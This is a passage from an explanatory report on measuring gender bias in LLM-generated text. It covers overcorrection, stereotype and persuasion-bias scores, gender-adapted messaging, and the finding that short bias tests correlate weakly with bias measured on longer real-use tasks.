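where O is the number of occupations and the two p values are the shares of male and female characters. Suppose that 90% of nurses in a country are women. A model that makes 90% of its fictional nurses women matches the workforce but has a score of 0.8 for that occupation, where 0 is equality. If it makes every nurse a woman, it scores 1 and fails both standards.

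The better standard depends on the use. A designer who wants profiles of typical hospital staff has a reason to match the workforce, whereas a parent may want stories in which any child can become a nurse. Current frequencies also partly reflect past barriers, so copying them can repeat the effects of those barriers.

Group frequencies matter more for who appears in a text than for how it describes a particular person. Even if male managers led larger teams on average, a letter about Laura should report the size of the team she led. If she and Daniel have the same record, group averages don't justify giving her the assistant's role.

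**Overcorrection** happens when a model moves past equality to the opposite pattern, as GPT-3.5's professor reviews did after a fairness instruction. Some scores rank an overcorrected model as less biased than an equal one. Lum and colleagues also calculate a stereotype score, the share of characters who fit the gender stereotype of their occupation minus the share who contradict it. They rank the model with the lowest score as the least biased, even if the score is negative, so a model that made every nurse a man and every mechanic a woman would score −1 and rank first. Ranking models by their distance from zero would avoid this.

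### When adapting to an audience becomes stereotyping

Sometimes the group is the audience, and a user may want the text to suit them. Islam (2026), in *Who Gets Which Message?*, had three LLMs write 1,320 short messages promoting either clean energy or fossil fuels. Each prompt specified the audience's gender, age group and US region, along with a theme such as the economy. Islam scored how forceful each message was with

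PBI = A + M + I

The persuasion bias index (PBI) adds up scores for agency, certainty and commands. The agency score (A) is the balance of high-agency and low-agency verbs, the certainty score (M) is the balance of words that express certainty, such as "will", and hedges, such as "might", and the command score (I) is a tenth of the number of commands.

| Model | Agency, women | Agency, men | Certainty, women | Certainty, men |
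|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.42 | 0.60 | −0.19 | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.66 | 0.50 | −0.32 | −0.18 |
| Mistral Large 2.1 | 0.34 | 0.30 | −0.26 | −0.14 |

Messages for men were significantly more certain in all three models, but the agency difference was significant only for GPT-4o. The whole index was significantly higher for men in GPT-4o and Llama.

The agency scores are based on limited evidence. Llama's published averages are consistent with each other if messages without a verb from the lexicon count as zero in the index but are left out of the agency average. In that case, only about 32 of its 220 messages for women and 38 of its 220 for men contained such a verb.

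The certainty score has a different problem, because it counts "can" as a hedge. One message to women that includes the line "Together, we can power our homes" gets the lowest possible score, though most readers would probably find it encouraging. Part of the gap in certainty scores may come from messages for women containing more slogans like this.

Even a well-measured difference could be good personalization if it served the recipients. A researcher could test this by randomly giving men and women both versions and comparing an outcome they care about, such as how well they understand the issue. Let u(group, version) be the average outcome. Adapting the text by gender helps both groups only if

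u(women, women's version) > u(women, men's version)

u(men, men's version) > u(men, women's version)

If men and women both do better with the men's version, the model is giving women a worse text. Islam did not measure effects on readers, so we can't tell from the study whether this happens. Persuasion is also a poor measure of whether readers do better, since a forceful message may benefit the campaign more than the reader.

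A guess based on a group average can still be wrong for an individual. If 60% of women prefer the warmer version, a model that chooses by gender gives the other 40% a version they like less. Asking people what they want avoids this. Using someone's group is easier to defend when it is relevant to the subject, for example when the model mentions the health risks of heat to an 80-year-old. Adaptation becomes stereotyping when the model uses the group to guess someone's interests, abilities or preferred tone without good evidence about that person.

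Reducing these differences can make a text less personal. *Pareto-Guided Teacher Alignment for Fair Personalized Text Generation* (Islam, 2026) compared several training methods on messages about climate and vaccination, and none was best on every measure of fairness and personalization. But the study measured personalization with an automatic score, so the trade-off may be different for actual readers.

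### Why results may not carry over to another task

Developers often test bias with short, artificial prompts and use the results to choose a model for other work. Lum and colleagues examined whether this is justified. In their standard test, they give a model the start of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and compare the probabilities it assigns to male and female next words.

They compared this with three longer tasks based on real uses, which they call RUTEd (Realistic Use and Tangible Effects) evaluations. The models wrote bedtime stories about children who grow up to have a given job, profiles of imaginary product users, and short paragraphs for people learning English. All the tasks used the same 40 occupations, half of them mostly female and half mostly male. For the longer tasks, each model wrote at least 30 texts per occupation, and the researchers classified each text by whether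 most of its gendered pronouns were male.

The table gives the rank correlation between the standard test and each longer task. Skew is the average share of male characters minus the share of female ones.

| Longer task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

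The average correlation is only 0.12. On the standard test, the middle-sized of three Llama 2 versions was the least biased, but only three of the nine results from longer texts showed the same, which is the number expected by chance. Results from the longer tasks also correlated weakly with one another, with averages of 0.04 to 0.18.

The study is too small to show that the tests are unrelated. It covered nine models, all from 2024 or earlier, and only seven provided the probabilities needed for the standard test. With seven models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily miss a moderate relationship. Still, a developer who relies on the short test has no good evidence that it predicts bias in longer texts.

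Lum and colleagues measured which gender appears, but agency scores can also change with the task, as Kumar and colleagues' stereotype scores did. Wan and Chang found that Llama 3 8B had the lowest gender score of the three models in biographies and the highest in professor reviews.

Evidence of harm is specific to the type of job, since a phrase that loses someone a research job may help them get a different one. A company whose product drafts reference letters should therefore test it on reference letters, using the kinds of facts its customers supply, and have people who make hiring decisions judge the results.
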